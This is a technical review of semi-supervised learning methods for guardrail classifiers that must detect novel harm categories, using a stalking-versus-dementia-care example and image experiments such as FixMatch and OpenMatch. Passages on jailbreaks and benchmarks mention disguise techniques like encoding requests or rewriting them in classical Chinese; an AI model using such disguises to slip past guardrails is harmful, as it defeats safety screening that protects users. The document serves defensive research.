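# Detecting novel harms without labelled examples: semi-supervised classifiers under class distribution mismatch

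## Classifying harms that no labelled example covers

A misuse classifier sorts an online service's traffic into harmful and harmless. Companies that run language models use such classifiers, called guardrails, to screen what users type and what the main model writes back. Guardrails are separate models, often small ones. Most are trained with supervised learning, in which people label a collection of examples and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. The company then runs the classifier on unlabelled traffic, although the labels it was trained on cover only the harms that somebody thought of in advance.

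Suppose a provider has labelled examples of fraud, hate speech and requests for malware, and of ordinary uses such as homework help and programming questions. It also has several million unlabelled conversations. In a few hundred of them, users try to work out where a former partner now lives and when that person leaves for work. In some others, families set up location sharing for a parent with dementia. The provider has no category for stalking, and neither group of conversations resembles anything in the labelled set. It wants to use the unlabelled conversations to detect the stalkers without flagging the families.

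### How unlabelled data enters training

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labelled set and a larger unlabelled one. *Robust Deep Semi-Supervised Learning A Brief Introduction* (Guo, Zhou and Li, 2022) gives the quantity that training minimises as L_s + λL_u, where L_s measures the model's errors on the labelled examples, L_u is a penalty from the unlabelled ones, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

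A common way to build L_u is to use pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions on unlabelled examples, reused as training labels. Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method for images in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*. It makes one lightly altered and one heavily altered copy of each unlabelled image. If the model's top probability for the lightly altered copy exceeds a confidence threshold, that prediction becomes the pseudo-label, and training pushes the prediction for the heavily altered copy towards it. Repeated retraining on pseudo-labels is called self-training.

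The recipe is weak because an ordinary classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the labelled classes and reserves none for "none of these". Suppose a stalker asks how to read location data off a phone, and the classifier gives "programming question" a probability of 0.97. That is above the 0.95 threshold, so the conversation enters the next round of training as an example of harmless programming. The unlabelled data has then made the classifier worse at detecting the novel harms the provider wanted it to catch. Yuan and colleagues report this pattern in images, where confidence scores of this kind run too high on pictures from unlabelled classes and the pseudo-labels become less accurate as a result.

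### Class distribution mismatch

Let C_l be the set of classes in the labelled data and C_u the set of classes in the unlabelled data. The class distribution mismatch relevant to novel harms occurs when C_l is a proper subset of C_u, so the unlabelled data contains every labelled class and at least one other. Guo and colleagues note that most research on mismatched classes assumes this case, because unlabelled data is easy to gather and passes through fewer human checks. They give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier whose unlabelled pictures include planes and ships. They trace interest in the problem to 2018, when Oliver and colleagues found that semi-supervised methods perform poorly with such pictures. For the provider, C_l contains the five labelled classes, and C_u contains those five plus stalking, dementia care and everything else people use a chatbot for.

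Labelled and unlabelled data can differ in other ways too, and it helps to keep these apart. Calderon-Ramirez, Yang and Elizondo (2022), in *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch*, distinguish unseen classes from three kinds of shift:

- Prior probability shift changes how common each class is, as when fraud makes up a fifth of the labelled set and a thousandth of the traffic.
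- Covariate shift changes what members of the same class look like, as when the familiar frauds arrive in another language.
- Concept shift changes the labels themselves, as when two reviewers disagree about the same conversation.

None of these requires a new class, though a real stream of traffic will probably show all of them at once.

Researchers have set two different tasks for classifiers that encounter items from outside C_l. In the closed-set task, as *Unsupervised Learning for Class Distribution Mismatch* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines it, the classifier only has to choose among the known classes, meaning those with labelled examples. The usual approach is to filter everything else out of the unlabelled data so that it does no damage. In the open-set task, the classifier must also recognise items that belong to no known class and label them all "other". Du and colleagues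 separate novel classes that occur in the unlabelled training data from those that first appear at test time. Neither kind has labelled examples, but the difference matters in practice because unlabelled data from March cannot contain a scam invented the following June.

An open-set method needs more than a habit of abstaining when unsure. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, point out that older classifiers with a "reject" option still assume that every input belongs to some known class, and reject only the ones they can't place with confidence. Open-set recognition instead draws a boundary around each known class and leaves the space beyond as unknown. The survey also gives a formula for how open a problem is:

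openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (training classes + test classes))

The provider has five labelled classes and the traffic contains seven, so openness is about 0.09. A problem with no novel classes scores 0. The formula uses only the number of classes, so the score would be the same whether the two extra classes were crimes or hobbies.

### Splitting the unknown in two

Most of the image research also doesn't distinguish one unknown class from another. In October 2026, Yuan and colleagues still divided unlabelled data into known-class and unknown-class samples. Their method arranges the known classes around a central point in the model's internal space and guides uncertain samples, which are probably unknown, towards that point. This design is sensible for photographs. If the known classes are cats and dogs, the task is to keep unknown classes such as ships and planes away from them,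 and it doesn't matter if ships and planes end up in the same place.

A harm classifier receives four kinds of traffic: known harm, such as fraud; known benign activity, such as homework help; novel harm, such as stalking; and novel benign activity, such as families looking after a parent. A method that separated known from novel activity perfectly would still put the stalkers and the families in the same group, and the provider would have to tell them apart.

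Grouping the unknown items by subject partly solves the problem. In open-world semi-supervised learning, also known as generalized class discovery, the algorithm must detect novel samples and organise them into coherent classes. But *SECOS* (2026) argues that existing methods of this kind only perform clustering, because researchers match the clusters to the true class names afterwards, using a labelled test set that a real deployment usually lacks. A provider would get groups of similar conversations with no names and no judgement of whether they are harmful.

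*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production guardrail at the security company Sangfor that gives each conversation a novelty score. The system turns the text into a vector, and the score is its average distance to the ten nearest training examples. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's own scores and clusters them. Staff review each cluster with at least 30 members and decide whether it is a new harm category, benign drift or noise, because the novelty score does not measure harm.

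That decision can be hard even for a person, because novel harm and novel benign activity often share a subject. For example, Sangfor identified gambling facilitation as a new category when a deployment customer, such as a bank, saw requests that the guardrail had let through. Content that discourages gambling uses much the same vocabulary. To keep the guardrail from classifying by topic alone, Ming and colleagues included harmless examples from the category's own topic in its training data.

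Other harms also resemble legitimate use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three rival laboratories of running over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to train their own models on the answers. Distillation, or training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, is also a legitimate technique that laboratories routinely use on their own models. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests. Its definition has to separate healthy engagement from attachment that crowds out a person's real relationships. OpenAI estimates that about 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened attachment, and many of the rest presumably come from people who simply enjoy the conversation.

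### New harms and new disguises

The literature on guardrails uses "novel" to describe both new harm categories and new attack styles. A request in a new harm category looks ordinary but concerns a subject the labels never covered. A new attack style presents a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form. Most attack styles are jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to produce what it would normally refuse. Ming and colleagues call the categories novel in content and the jailbreaks novel in form. They test three threats of each kind, including misinformation about physical harm (content) and requests rewritten in classical Chinese (form).

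Benchmarks can classify harms separately from attack techniques, as *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) does with 11 harm categories and 13 techniques. It applies the various techniques to 720 plain prompts, 620 harmful and 100 harmless, to produce 6,406 disguised ones. Encoding a request for help with fraud as a string of letters and digits does not change its harm category. Because the harmless prompts are disguised in the same ways, the benchmark can also show whether a guardrail is merely flagging the disguise.

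Good results on jailbroken prompts about familiar harms are weak evidence of good results on new kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) tested the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model on jailbroken prompts from familiar harm areas, and between 93% and 97% of its replies avoided disallowed content. On new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, the same model scored 51% and 27%. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI built the new sets around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and the test measured a model's replies, not a classifier's verdicts. Even so, a developer who had looked only at the jailbreak scores would have had no reason to expect such low scores on the new sets.

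The cleanest way to study new subject matter is a held-out category test, which removes a whole category from training and measures how well the classifier detects it. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, ran a version of this test on advertisements for illegal goods and services. They name new categories and deliberate obfuscation as separate reasons why classifiers with fixed categories get worse over time. Their detector was a language model with a handful of labelled examples in its prompt, and they left out the examples of one illicit category at a time. Performance fell by less than 6% for more than half of the 12 categories. This is encouraging for detecting novel harms, but the test held out only illicit categories, so it does not show how the detector would handle an unfamiliar kind of legal advertisement.

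### Counting hits and false alarms

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags an item. The table gives made-up counts for 10,000 of the provider's conversations at one threshold.

| Group | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known harm | 160 | 144 |
| Novel harm | 40 | 8 |
| Known benign | 9,000 | 18 |
| Novel benign | 800 | 80 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags (152 of 200, or 76%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (98 of 9,800, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (152 of 250, or about 61%). F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, which here is about 0.68. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful and harmless items alike, so recall and the false positive rate rise together.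 Precision also depends on how rare the harm is, so precision measured on a test set may not hold on live traffic.

These respectable totals obscure the classifier's poor performance on novel harm, which is what the provider cares about. Recall is 20% on novel harm, against 90% on known harm, and the false positive rate on novel benign activity is 10%, fifty times the rate on known benign activity. If the provider used an open-set method that worked perfectly and flagged everything outside the known classes, recall on novel harm would rise to 100%, but the provider would also flag all 800 novel benign conversations.

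F1 alone can mislead in a similar way. Before any retraining, Sangfor's guardrail caught 43% of harmful gambling requests and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones, for an F1 of 52 out of 100. Its F1 on role-play jailbreaks was 84, even though it blocked 67% of the harmless prompts, because it caught 97% of the harmful ones. The choice of harmless test items matters just as much. Waibl and colleagues leave borderline content out of their moderation tests, so a low false positive rate there is weak evidence of how rarely a classifier would flag harmless requests that are close to a new harm.

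The question is whether unlabelled data can raise a classifier's recall on novel harms without also raising its false positive rate on novel benign activity. Researchers therefore need to report both figures for the same classifier at the same threshold. They have studied parts of this problem in work on photographs, radio signals, fraud and language-model prompts.

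## Image experiments on unlabelled data from unseen classes

Most of the evidence on how novel classes affect semi-supervised training comes from experiments on small photographs. Researchers take a collection of labelled pictures, hide most of the labels, and leave some classes out of the labelled part. They call these classes "unseen", although pictures of them occur in the unlabelled data. The usual collection is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. The researchers keep the hidden labels, so they can check afterwards how training treated each picture, which a provider can't do with real traffic.

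### How FixMatch absorbs a novel class

Many of these experiments use FixMatch or one of its descendants. In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) combined pseudo-labels with two altered copies of each unlabelled picture, which is now the usual recipe. The weak copy is shifted slightly and, half of the time, flipped, while the strong copy is heavily distorted and has a patch missing. Each training step uses 64 labelled pictures and 448 unlabelled ones. If the model's top probability for the weak copy reaches 0.95, the top class becomes the pseudo-label and the picture's loss is −log p, where p is the probability of that class on the strong copy. Otherwise the loss is zero. The average over all 448 pictures, l_u, is added to the labelled loss, l_s, with a weight λ of 1. FixMatch works well when the labelled and unlabelled classes match. With only 250 labels, it classified 94.93%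 of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly.

Suppose the labelled classes are the six animals, and an unlabelled picture shows an aeroplane against a blue sky. Because the model was trained on pictures of birds against blue skies, it might give the weak copy probabilities of 0.96 for bird, 0.01 each for deer, frog and horse, and 0.005 each for cat and dog. "Bird" passes the threshold and becomes the pseudo-label. If the model then gives the strong copy a bird probability of 0.55, the loss is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60, and training can reduce it only by raising the probability that the aeroplane is a bird. An even split of about 0.17 per class is the closest available output to "no animal here", but it would raise the loss to 1.79.

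A picture of a truck that scores 0.70 for horse is left out of training at first because it falls below the threshold. But Sohn and colleagues observe that predictions grow more confident as training goes on, so more pictures pass the threshold later. They count this as an advantage when the classes match, because the model starts on easy pictures and works up to hard ones. When the unlabelled data contains novel classes, it also gives the truck more chances to pass the threshold.

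Han, Ye and Zhan (2023), in *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning*, examined which classes a model assigns to such pictures. They used plain pseudo-labelling, without FixMatch's two copies, on 2,400 labelled pictures of animals and 20,000 unlabelled pictures. In the extreme case, every unlabelled picture showed a vehicle. The final model put almost all vehicles into a single animal class, and it also misclassified many pictures of the other five animals into that class. The first pseudo-labels on the vehicles were already imbalanced, and the imbalance grew with retraining. Han and colleagues suggest that labelled animals can correct bad pseudo-labels on other animals but not on vehicles, because the labelled set contains no vehicles.

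The same thing could happen to the provider. If the classifier labels many stalking conversations as "programming question", it may start giving that label to some of the malware requests it used to catch.

Han and colleagues also tested whether labelling the novel pictures, which were of vehicles, would help. With the vehicles left out of training, accuracy on the animals was 76.21%. Assigning each kind of vehicle consistently to a different animal class gave 75.99%, so consistent but wrong pseudo-labels didn't help. Putting all vehicles into one extra class gave 77.95%, and giving each kind of vehicle its own true class gave 79.25%. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, the figures were 58.68%, 50.52%, 58.76% and 63.90%, in the same order. Their explanation is that learning to tell aeroplanes from trucks by their wings also helps to tell birds from dogs. Novel classes therefore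 contain information that a classifier can use, but the largest gains came from their true labels, which a novel harm by definition doesn't have.

### The first tests and the first safeguards

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that the standard tests hide labels at random, so every unlabelled picture belongs to a known class. But someone building a system to recognise ten people might have a few labelled photographs of each and a large pile of unlabelled photographs, few of which show any of the ten.

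The researchers trained models to classify the six CIFAR-10 animal classes, with 400 labels for each. The unlabelled pictures came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of these were outside the six, so a 25% mismatch means that one of the four was novel. Adding unlabelled pictures from mismatched classes could produce a higher error rate than training on the 2,400 labelled pictures alone. This surprised the researchers, since all the methods had beaten the labels-only baseline when the classes matched. The baseline was strong because they ran 1,000 tuning trials for it, as many as for each semi-supervised method. However, they did not retune the methods for mismatched data, and they say that doing so might narrow the gap.

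Two early "safe" methods tried to stop the damage by keeping suspected novel items out of training or reducing their influence. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Distribution Mismatch*, introduced Uncertainty-Aware Self-Distillation (UASD), which counters overconfidence by averaging the predictions that all earlier versions of the model made for each unlabelled picture during training. If the aeroplane came out as a bird with probability 0.96 in one round, as a deer in the next and as a frog in the third, its highest average would be only about a third. UASD discards pictures whose highest average falls below a threshold, which it resets in every round to the average confidence on a separate set of labelled pictures. It then trains the model towards the averaged probabilities for the remaining pictures, so an aeroplane that passes the threshold does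 less harm than it would with a hard label of "bird".

On CIFAR-100, with 50 known classes and half of the unlabelled classes novel, Chen and colleagues measured error rates of 39.79% for training on labelled data alone, 43.30% for pseudo-labelling and 35.93% for UASD. UASD averages predictions from different versions of the model, so it can't expose a mistake that every version makes, such as mistaking an aeroplane for a bird.

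Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, weight each unlabelled picture instead of either keeping or discarding it. Their method, DS3L, alternates between two updates. It first adjusts the classifier to reduce the labelled loss plus the weighted unlabelled loss. Then it measures the new classifier's error on the labelled pictures and changes the weighting function in the direction that would have reduced this error. Pictures that make the model worse at recognising labelled animals lose influence. The procedure takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

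The paper proves that DS3L is never worse than learning from labels alone when both are measured by empirical risk, the average loss on the labelled training examples. The labels-only model in the theorem is by definition the one with the lowest such loss, so the theorem shows only that DS3L matches it on those examples, and gives no guarantee for new pictures. The experiments are better evidence. Many of the competing methods fell below the labels-only baseline once 40% of the unlabelled pictures came from novel classes, while DS3L still beat it when the share exceeded 60%.

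Both kinds of filter have drawbacks, according to *Semi-Supervised Learning via Weight-aware Distillation under Class Distribution Mismatch* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). A hard threshold like UASD's also discards many pictures from known classes. DS3L gives more weight to pictures whose altered copies the model classifies consistently, and these include many from novel classes.

*USE* (2026) is a recent filter of this kind. It trains a model on the labelled set alone, uses it to score how uncertain each unlabelled item is, and removes the uninformative items before semi-supervised training. This improved accuracy on Yelp reviews as well as photographs.

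### Adding novel classes without removing known ones

He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, object that the earlier tests changed two things at once. Because those tests kept the size of the unlabelled set fixed, adding pictures from unseen classes meant removing pictures from known ones. In a set of 20,000 pictures, raising the unseen-class share from 0 to 60% cuts the known-class pictures from 20,000 to 8,000. Either change might cause a drop in accuracy.

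An experiment by He and colleagues supports the objection. When they kept the number of novel-class pictures constant and removed the known-class ones, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 0.603 to 0.419. Some of the drop in accuracy that earlier papers attributed to novel classes was probably due to the loss of useful known-class data.

Their main experiment does the reverse. The first five CIFAR-10 classes are known and the last five are novel, with 25,000 training pictures in each group and 100 labels in total. The researchers keep the number of known-class pictures in the unlabelled set constant and add a growing share of the novel-class ones. Each figure below is the average accuracy of three runs. PseudoLabel is plain pseudo-labelling, and FreeMatch replaces FixMatch's fixed threshold with one that adapts. MTCF and OpenMatch both try to filter out novel items, and OpenMatch adds a separate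 detector for each known class.

| Method | No novel-class pictures | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.617 |
| UASD | 0.618 | 0.616 | 0.618 |
| PseudoLabel | 0.677 | 0.660 | 0.654 |
| MTCF | 0.772 | 0.723 | 0.692 |
| OpenMatch | 0.713 | 0.595 | 0.473 |
| FreeMatch | 0.760 | 0.635 | 0.440 |
| FixMatch | 0.612 | 0.514 | 0.365 |

He and colleagues conclude that novel classes do not necessarily harm semi-supervised learning and can sometimes improve it. This fairly corrects the view that they always do harm, but the results look worse than the conclusion suggests. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 13 of the 15 methods lost accuracy between the first column and the last, even though the controlled design had removed the confounding factor. Six finished below the labels-only baseline, including OpenMatch, which was designed for this situation.

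The favourable cases are also weaker than they look. On CIFAR-100, accuracy for UDA, a close relative of FixMatch, rose from 0.380 to 0.396 as novel-class pictures were added, but it was always below the 0.422 achieved by training on the labelled data alone. UASD's accuracy stayed flat for a similar reason. It scored 0.618 with no novel classes present, against 0.617 for labelled data alone, so in this experiment it learned almost nothing even from unlabelled pictures of known classes, and adding novel classes therefore made little difference. MTCF lost 0.08 but still finished with the highest score of all the methods. A provider choosing between them should give more weight to a method's final accuracy than to the size of its drop.

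The absolute figures call for some caution. With no novel-class pictures in the unlabelled set, FixMatch scored only 0.612, slightly below the labels-only baseline, although its designers reached almost 95% with a similar number of labels per class. The two experiments used different networks and software, and He and colleagues had only five classes to tell apart, so something in their set-up evidently suited FixMatch badly. UASD also did much better in its designers' experiments. The control may also be incomplete. If training draws its batches at random from the unlabelled set, adding 25,000 novel-class pictures leaves fewer known-class ones in each batch, even though their total hasn't changed.

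He and colleagues accept that the older design is also useful in practice, because people who collect unlabelled data usually have a set of a given size and don't know what share of it is novel. The older tests are relevant to a provider wondering whether a million raw conversations are as good as a million clean ones. If the provider already has the million and is deciding whether to filter them, He and colleagues' results are more relevant, since filtering removes the novel items and ideally leaves the known ones in place.

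The paper's results on news articles should be the most relevant to guardrails, which classify text, but they are too erratic to support strong conclusions. FixMatch scored 0.852 with no novel-class articles included and 0.903 with all of them, while PseudoLabel fell from 0.960 to 0.868. FlexMatch, another variant with an adaptive threshold, scored 0.734 with none of the novel-class articles, 0.957 with 40% of them and 0.803 with half.

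### Near and far classes

He and colleagues compared novel classes that resemble the known ones with novel classes that are unrelated to them. In each condition, they added 5,000 images from a single novel class. The near condition used one of the remaining CIFAR-10 classes, and the far condition used one digit from MNIST, a collection of scanned handwritten numerals.

Most methods did worse with the digits, even though digits look nothing like animals such as deer. FlexMatch scored 0.770 with no novel class, between 0.640 and 0.682 with a near one, and between 0.586 and 0.619 with digits. FixMatch was an exception. It scored about 0.70 with digits, well above its 0.612 with no novel class, and between 0.504 and 0.710 with near classes.

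He and colleagues also describe most methods as more robust in the far condition, which seems to contradict this. But they measure robustness by how much the score varies from one novel class to another, so a method counts as robust if every digit lowers its score by the same amount. VAT, which trains a model to withstand tiny worst-case changes to a picture, varied less with digits than with near classes, but its accuracy was lower with every digit than with any near class.

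The provider's traffic also contains far material, such as pasted server logs or spam in a language missing from the labelled set. These results give the provider no reason to assume that such material is safe to leave in just because it looks nothing like fraud or homework. *USE* also reports that both near and far items can reduce performance, in different ways.

### Accuracy on the known classes only

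All the accuracy figures so far come from test sets that contain only known classes. A model that calls every aeroplane a bird loses no accuracy, because the test set contains no aeroplanes. Its score falls only if learning from aeroplanes makes it worse at telling birds from dogs. A guardrail could therefore score perfectly on such a test and still let every stalker through, if stalking were an unseen class.

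The early safe methods have the same limit. Du and colleagues class both DS3L and UASD as closed-set methods. If UASD worked flawlessly on the provider's data, it would keep the stalking conversations out of training, along with those of the families caring for a parent. But the classifier would still assign the next stalker's conversation one of its five labels, and the closest might well be "programming question".

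Two of the papers measure how well a method finds novel items. Guo, Zhang and colleagues checked whether DS3L's weights separate known from novel pictures in the unlabelled set. With 60% of the CIFAR-10 pictures novel, a randomly chosen novel picture received a higher weight than a randomly chosen known one in 10.47% of pairs. Ranking by an ordinary classifier's confidence made this error in 15.03% of pairs. The weights are therefore a usable signal of novelty, although DS3L uses them only to decide which pictures to give less influence in training.

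The other measurement is more encouraging, because more unlabelled examples of a novel class helped a model to recognise that class. In an appendix, He and colleagues tested two methods, ORCA and SORL, that sort novel items into classes of their own. As the share of novel-class pictures in the unlabelled set increased from a fifth to all of it, SORL's accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.888 on novel classes and from 0.502 to 0.729 on known classes. ORCA also improved on both.

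But someone still has to decide what each group is, and the groups in this test were large. Even at the lowest setting, the unlabelled set held about 1,000 pictures of each novel class and at most 25,000 pictures of known classes. The provider has a few hundred stalking conversations among several million.

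## OpenMatch and later methods that set unknown classes apart

UASD and DS3L limit the damage that novel pictures do during training, but the finished classifier still cannot mark an item as outside the known classes. Open-set methods add this ability and use the unlabelled data to train it. *OpenMatch* (Saito, Kim and Saenko, 2021) introduced the design that most later methods modify.

### How OpenMatch rejects an item

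OpenMatch puts an ordinary classifier and a set of one-vs-all classifiers, one for each known class, on top of a shared network. Each one-vs-all classifier splits its own probability of 1 between "belongs to this class" and "does not", so all of them can reject the same item, which an ordinary classifier cannot do.

Let yes_k be the probability of "belongs" from the one-vs-all classifier for class k. For a labelled example of class y, the loss is

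−log(yes_y) − log(1 − yes_j),

where j is the wrong class with the highest "belongs" probability. A labelled fraud conversation raises the fraud classifier's "belongs" and lowers the one other "belongs" that was most badly wrong.

OpenMatch decides whether a new item is an outlier by taking the ordinary classifier's top class and checking that class's one-vs-all classifier. If the one-vs-all classifier gives a "belongs" probability below 0.5, OpenMatch treats the item as an outlier. For example, the ordinary classifier gave the label "programming question" a probability of 0.97 when a stalker asked how to read location data off a phone. If the one-vs-all classifier for programming gives a "belongs" probability of only 0.30, OpenMatch still rejects that label.

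The labelled set contains no outliers. The programming classifier has learned to separate programming from fraud, hate speech, malware and homework, but that training doesn't force it to give stalking a low score. OpenMatch therefore also trains the one-vs-all classifiers on unlabelled pictures. It crops each picture in two random ways and penalises the squared difference between the outputs for the two crops. If "belongs" is 0.7 for one crop and 0.4 for the other, that class adds 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 to the penalty. The penalty never assigns a class, so it can't teach the model that an aeroplane is a bird. A second, smaller penalty discourages outputs close to 0.5. After ten rounds, OpenMatch starts sorting the unlabelled pictures with the 0.5 rule and training on the presumed inliers with FixMatch. It repeats the sorting in every later round.

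With six animal classes known, four vehicle classes novel and 100 labels per class, OpenMatch misclassified 7.1% of the animals, compared with 29.8% for FixMatch and 30.5% for training on labels alone. Saito and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel picture gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. OpenMatch reached 99.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of detector reached 64.7% when trained on labels alone and 60.4% when trained with FixMatch on all the data, so indiscriminate pseudo-labelling had made novelty slightly harder to detect. Most of OpenMatch's improvement came from the consistency penalty. With 400 labels per class and no FixMatch step, adding the penalty raised AUROC from 75.8% to 96.8%.

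Saito and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 model on pictures from four other collections that were absent from the unlabelled data. Its AUROC averaged 95.0%, compared with 91.6% for a model trained with labels on every animal picture. Learning from unlabelled vehicles had also helped the model recognise house numbers as unfamiliar. This gives the provider reason to hope that unlabelled traffic from March could help detect a scam invented in June. But a model trained on 20 ImageNet classes scored only 80.8% on flowers, compared with 88.2% for its fully labelled counterpart.

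At best, OpenMatch would label both the stalkers and the families caring for a parent as outliers. It could easily do worse, and might miss the novel harm while flagging the novel benign activity. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that outliers resembling a known class are hard to detect, and a stalker's question about phone data resembles programming, whereas a family's questions about a parent's memory resemble nothing in the labelled set.

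### One extra class for everything unknown

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks items, without setting a threshold. A working system also needs a threshold, and OpenMatch proved fragile once one was set. Besides the accuracy loss that He and colleagues measured in 2025, OpenMatch performed poorly when labels were scarce. In *IOMatch*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2023) repeated the animals-and-vehicles experiment with only four labelled pictures per class. OpenMatch classified 43.63% of the animals correctly, compared with 81.58% for FixMatch, which has no detector. OpenMatch's detector had learned from only 24 pictures and rejected a large share of the unlabelled animals, so the classifier could not learn from them.

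IOMatch avoids this early yes-or-no decision. It multiplies the ordinary classifier's probability for each known class, p_k, by the one-vs-all "belongs" probability for the same class, and gives whatever is left over to a single extra class:

q_k = p_k × yes_k for each known class, and q_other = Σ p_k × (1 − yes_k).

Suppose a conversation has p = 0.80 for programming, 0.15 for homework and 0.05 for malware, with "belongs" probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40. The products are 0.24, 0.03 and 0.02, which leaves 0.71 for "other". If the largest of these four values exceeds 0.5, IOMatch uses all four as a soft training target for a third classifier, which includes "other" as a class. IOMatch still trains on known items that it wrongly assigns to "other" early on, so later rounds can correct the mistake.

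With four labels per class, IOMatch raised accuracy on the animals to 89.68%. Li and colleagues also tested it on animals and vehicles together, using balanced accuracy, the average recall over the six animal classes and "other". IOMatch scored 75.08%, while OpenMatch scored 14.37%, about what a classifier would get by putting every picture into one class.

Balanced accuracy gives very little weight to novelty, however. With the six animal classes known, "other" counts for one seventh of the score, and with 80 known classes on CIFAR-100 it counts for 1/81. With 25 labels per class, FixMatch classified 92.94% of the animals correctly. It has no "other" class, so its recall on vehicles would be zero, but its balanced accuracy would be six sevenths of 92.94%, or 79.7%, slightly above IOMatch's 78.96%. Li and colleagues left FixMatch out of this comparison because it can't detect novel classes,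 and a method can apparently score well on balanced accuracy without detecting many of them.

Later methods kept the extra "other" class but changed how it gets its examples. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *SCOMatch*, argue that earlier detectors rely too heavily on the labelled data. A few labelled pictures don't represent a whole class, so a boundary drawn around them starts out wrong, and self-training on the results can't correct it. In each batch, SCOMatch finds the few unlabelled items whose highest known-class probability is lowest and adds them to a short queue, from which the oldest items drop out. It then uses the queue as labelled data for "other", drawing as many examples from it as from the real labelled set. Because the queue turns over quickly, a wrongly chosen item can't harm training for long. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 13.4% in known-class accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet,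 a collection of small pictures in 200 classes.

*CaliMatch* (Bae, Kim and Do, 2025) tackles overconfidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct. In every round of training, CaliMatch estimates the model's accuracy from a labelled validation set and adjusts the confidence of both the classifier and the detector to match. This should stop many bad pseudo-labels from passing the threshold. But labelled data contains only known classes, so even if the validation set shows that a probability of 0.97 is too high for programming questions in general, it can't show how the model handles stalking.

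All three successors would label both a stalker's conversation and a family's conversation "other". Wang and colleagues chose this explicitly, arguing that learning to distinguish among the unknown classes would take capacity away from the known classes, which are the focus of the task. For a harm classifier, distinguishing among the unknown classes matters more.

### When the novel class is rare

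Most of these experiments use unlabelled data in which every class is about equally common, but real harms are rare. If the provider has 400 stalking conversations among 4 million, only about one in 22 batches would contain one, at FixMatch's batch size of 448. SCOMatch would still add items to its queue from every batch. These would mostly be odd examples of known classes and novel benign conversations, so the classifier would learn to associate "other" with unfamiliar harmless activity. It would put stalking conversations in "other" only if they resembled that activity.

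Yuan and colleagues address data that is both imbalanced and open-set. Their classifier produces an amount of evidence for each known class. Uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum of that number and the total evidence. With five classes, uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and 5/50, or 0.1, when the total evidence is 45. The method treats the most uncertain 10% of each batch as probable unknowns and guides them towards a central point, the hub. It spaces the known classes evenly around the hub so that common classes don't crowd out rare ones.

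On CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, the even spacing raised accuracy on rare known classes from 33% to 64%. When the unlabelled data was imbalanced, the special treatment of novel classes in earlier work often did more harm than good. On CIFAR-100 with ten labels per class, the new method beat the next best method, plain FixMatch, by 3.25 points, and FixMatch beat every earlier open-set method tested. On ImageNet-100, the new method scored 27.52%, compared with 15.17% for CaliMatch and 27.39% for FreeMatch, which makes no allowance for novel classes.

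Yuan and colleagues report accuracy on known classes only, so their results don't show whether the method would detect a rare novel class. The fixed 10% is a guess at how much of a batch is unknown. In their tests, 20% worked nearly as well, which suggests that known-class accuracy doesn't depend much on the guess. Ten percent of the provider's 4 million conversations is 400,000. Even if those included all 400 stalking conversations, 999 in every 1,000 conversations at the hub would be something else.

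### Clusters and names

Class discovery assigns each item to either a known class or one of several new numbered clusters. In principle, it could separate the stalkers from the families, for example by putting the stalkers in cluster 6 and the families in cluster 7.

The cluster numbers have no meaning because training never connects them to anything outside the data. If the algorithm swapped 6 and 7 throughout, it would fit the data equally well. Researchers name the clusters afterwards using Hungarian matching, which pairs cluster numbers with true class names so that as many test items as possible are correct. If cluster 6 holds 300 stalkers and 40 families, the procedure names it "stalking", but only because the test labels identify the stalkers. The provider has no such labels, and there is a proof that unlabelled data alone is not enough to determine which of the two clusters is harmful.

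Rare classes are a problem for class-discovery methods too. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, object that these methods typically assume that the novel classes are about equal in size, or that their number is known. The provider doesn't know how large the novel classes are or how many there are. A method designed for equal clusters might split a popular hobby into three clusters and leave the few hundred stalkers inside one of them.

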